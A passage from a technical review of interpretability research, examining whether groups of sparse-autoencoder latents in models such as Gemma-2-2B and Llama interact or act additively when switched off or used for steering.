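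*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same steering intervention can have different or even opposite effects in different contexts. Ma and colleagues fitted a separate model for each prompt, so their low residuals don't imply that a latent has the same effect across prompts.

### Groups of latents for countries and facts

Deng and colleagues started with latents that fire together and then tested what those latents do. They studied Gemma-2-2B on three tasks: stating the capital, currency or language of 10 countries, translating 11 words into three languages, and transforming 8 verbs, for example into the past tense or a synonym.

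They measured co-activation across a whole prompt, not within one token. For each token, they took the five strongest latents at every layer, then correlated each latent's strength across tokens with that of latents in the next layer. They linked two latents if the correlation exceeded 0.9, then discarded latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining connected groups are their components.

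A prompt about China's capital mentions China only once, so two latents that fire only on "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. The components for countries are therefore close to groups of latents that fire on the same word, except that the links run between layers. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives from the previous one, many links may also join two latents that represent the same feature at successive layers. Clarke and colleagues instead counted how often latents at one layer fired on the same token over millions of tokens.

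Deng and colleagues switched off the component for the country or fact in the question and amplified the one for a different country or fact. They counted the change as a success when the model gave the answer matching the amplified component. The table gives the average success rates, where "concept" means a country, word or verb and "relation" means what the question asks about it.

| What they changed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
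|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

When they replaced both China and "capital" with Nigeria and "currency", for example, the model could answer "naira" to a question about China's capital. If changing the concept and changing the relation succeeded independently of each other, we would expect both to succeed in 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of cases for country facts, almost exactly the observed 90%. For translation the expected rate is 74%, higher than the observed 64%, so there the two changes seem to get in each other's way. (The researchers adjusted the strengths again for the combined changes, so this comparison is approximate.)

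These results are good evidence that a model can reuse the same parts in new combinations, but not that the parts interact as defined here, because adding scores could produce the same answers, as in the Abuja example. Switching off the China component made the model favour other capitals, with Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Switching off the "capital" component left Beijing and Shanghai among the top answers but also raised "China". We would expect both results if the China component promotes everything related to China and the "capital" component promotes capital cities.

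The failures also fit this explanation. Changing the relation to "synonym" or "antonym" never worked. Deng and colleagues point out that these relations have no fixed set of answers to promote, since almost any word can be an antonym of something. The model has to calculate the answer from the verb, which a component that only raises the scores of certain words can't do. But changing the relation to "first letter", which has only 26 possible answers, worked 81% of the time.

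In the country task, changing only the most influential latent for each concept or relation gave success rates of 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. The full groups therefore added 10 to 15 percentage points, and one latent was enough in most cases. Switching off the components for countries and their facts left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, but lowered it to 93% on translation. The components for verbs were much less specific, and switching them off lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%. A larger model, Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results on the country task, with success rates of 93% for concepts, 97% for relations and 92% for both together.

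Human choices also contributed to the success rates. Deng and colleagues selected the components by hand, partly based on the effects of switching them off, and chose the amplification strengths that worked best on each task. They also replaced the activation vectors at each layer with the autoencoder's output. Grant and colleagues found that this kind of replacement shifts vectors away from their natural distribution. Showing that the groups are effective because their latents fire together would require comparing them with equally large groups of latents that influence the same answers but don't fire together.

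### Steering with several latents

Steering with several helpful latents is often only slightly better than steering with one, although the gains should be larger if the latents' effects added up. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an experiment in steering a Llama model towards the Eiffel Tower, using several latents for the tower was only marginally better than using one well-chosen latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) lists how several latents combine or interfere as an open challenge. PolySAE's steering test doesn't settle this because it used only the sum of two directions.

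Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B with 100 to 1,500 latents, chosen by how strongly their activity was associated with the desired behaviour. As the number of latents increased, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They then kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these mixed sets worked better than the original top 100.

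This could happen without any interaction, since some highly ranked latents may have harmful effects of their own, as we would expect from the results of Guo and colleagues. Liu and colleagues improved the selection by adding latents with directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones. On Llama-2-7B, this raised success at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% with one selection method, but most of the other gains were smaller. They think the autoencoder had split one concept into several latents whose similar directions reinforce one another when added, which is also an additive explanation.

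Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding 1,024 subsets of 16 directions from CorrSteer, a method that selects latents whose activity correlates with correct answers. For each subset, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. An additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779.

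These interactions are much stronger than those from removing latents, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. The 16 directions belong to 16 different layers, from 12 to 30, so adding one at an early layer changes the computation before the next is added. The result therefore doesn't concern features in a single activation vector. Accuracy also changes only when a different answer gets the highest score, which creates interactions even if the directions' effects on the scores are additive. The benefit of pairs varied by subject, with 100 questions in each. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law.

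### Does co-occurrence predict interaction?

The 16 latents in each of Ma and colleagues' removal experiments were all active on the same token, yet their effects were mostly close to additive, so being active together is not enough to produce a strong interaction. Ma and colleagues measured interactions but did not test whether they are stronger for pairs that fire together unusually often in text than for other pairs. Deng and colleagues measured co-activation but not interactions.

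*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) tested the simpler question of whether correlations between latents in different layers of GPT-2 Small reflect causal links, by switching some of the latents off. The correlations often, but not always, matched causal links. Unlike latents in different layers, however, latents on the same vector cannot cause one another's activity.

How often two features occur together may be related to whether a model responds to the pair in a special way. A frequent pair appears more often in training, so the model has more opportunity to learn such a response. But the pair may not need one if each feature contributes its own information and the sum is enough. If one feature always implies another, the second may even be redundant for a particular prediction, as when a model that already detects Python gains nothing from a separate check for computer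 code.

A direct test would measure the interaction between pairs of latents with high, average and low phi coefficients, on many tokens where both latents are active. The pairs would need similar strengths and similar overlap between their decoder directions, because strong or overlapping latents can interact more just because they change the vector more. Researchers would also have to check that removing one latent leaves a vector close to natural ones. If two latents never occur separately, removing one may never leave such a vector, and a high phi would then make the interaction harder to measure instead of easier to predict.
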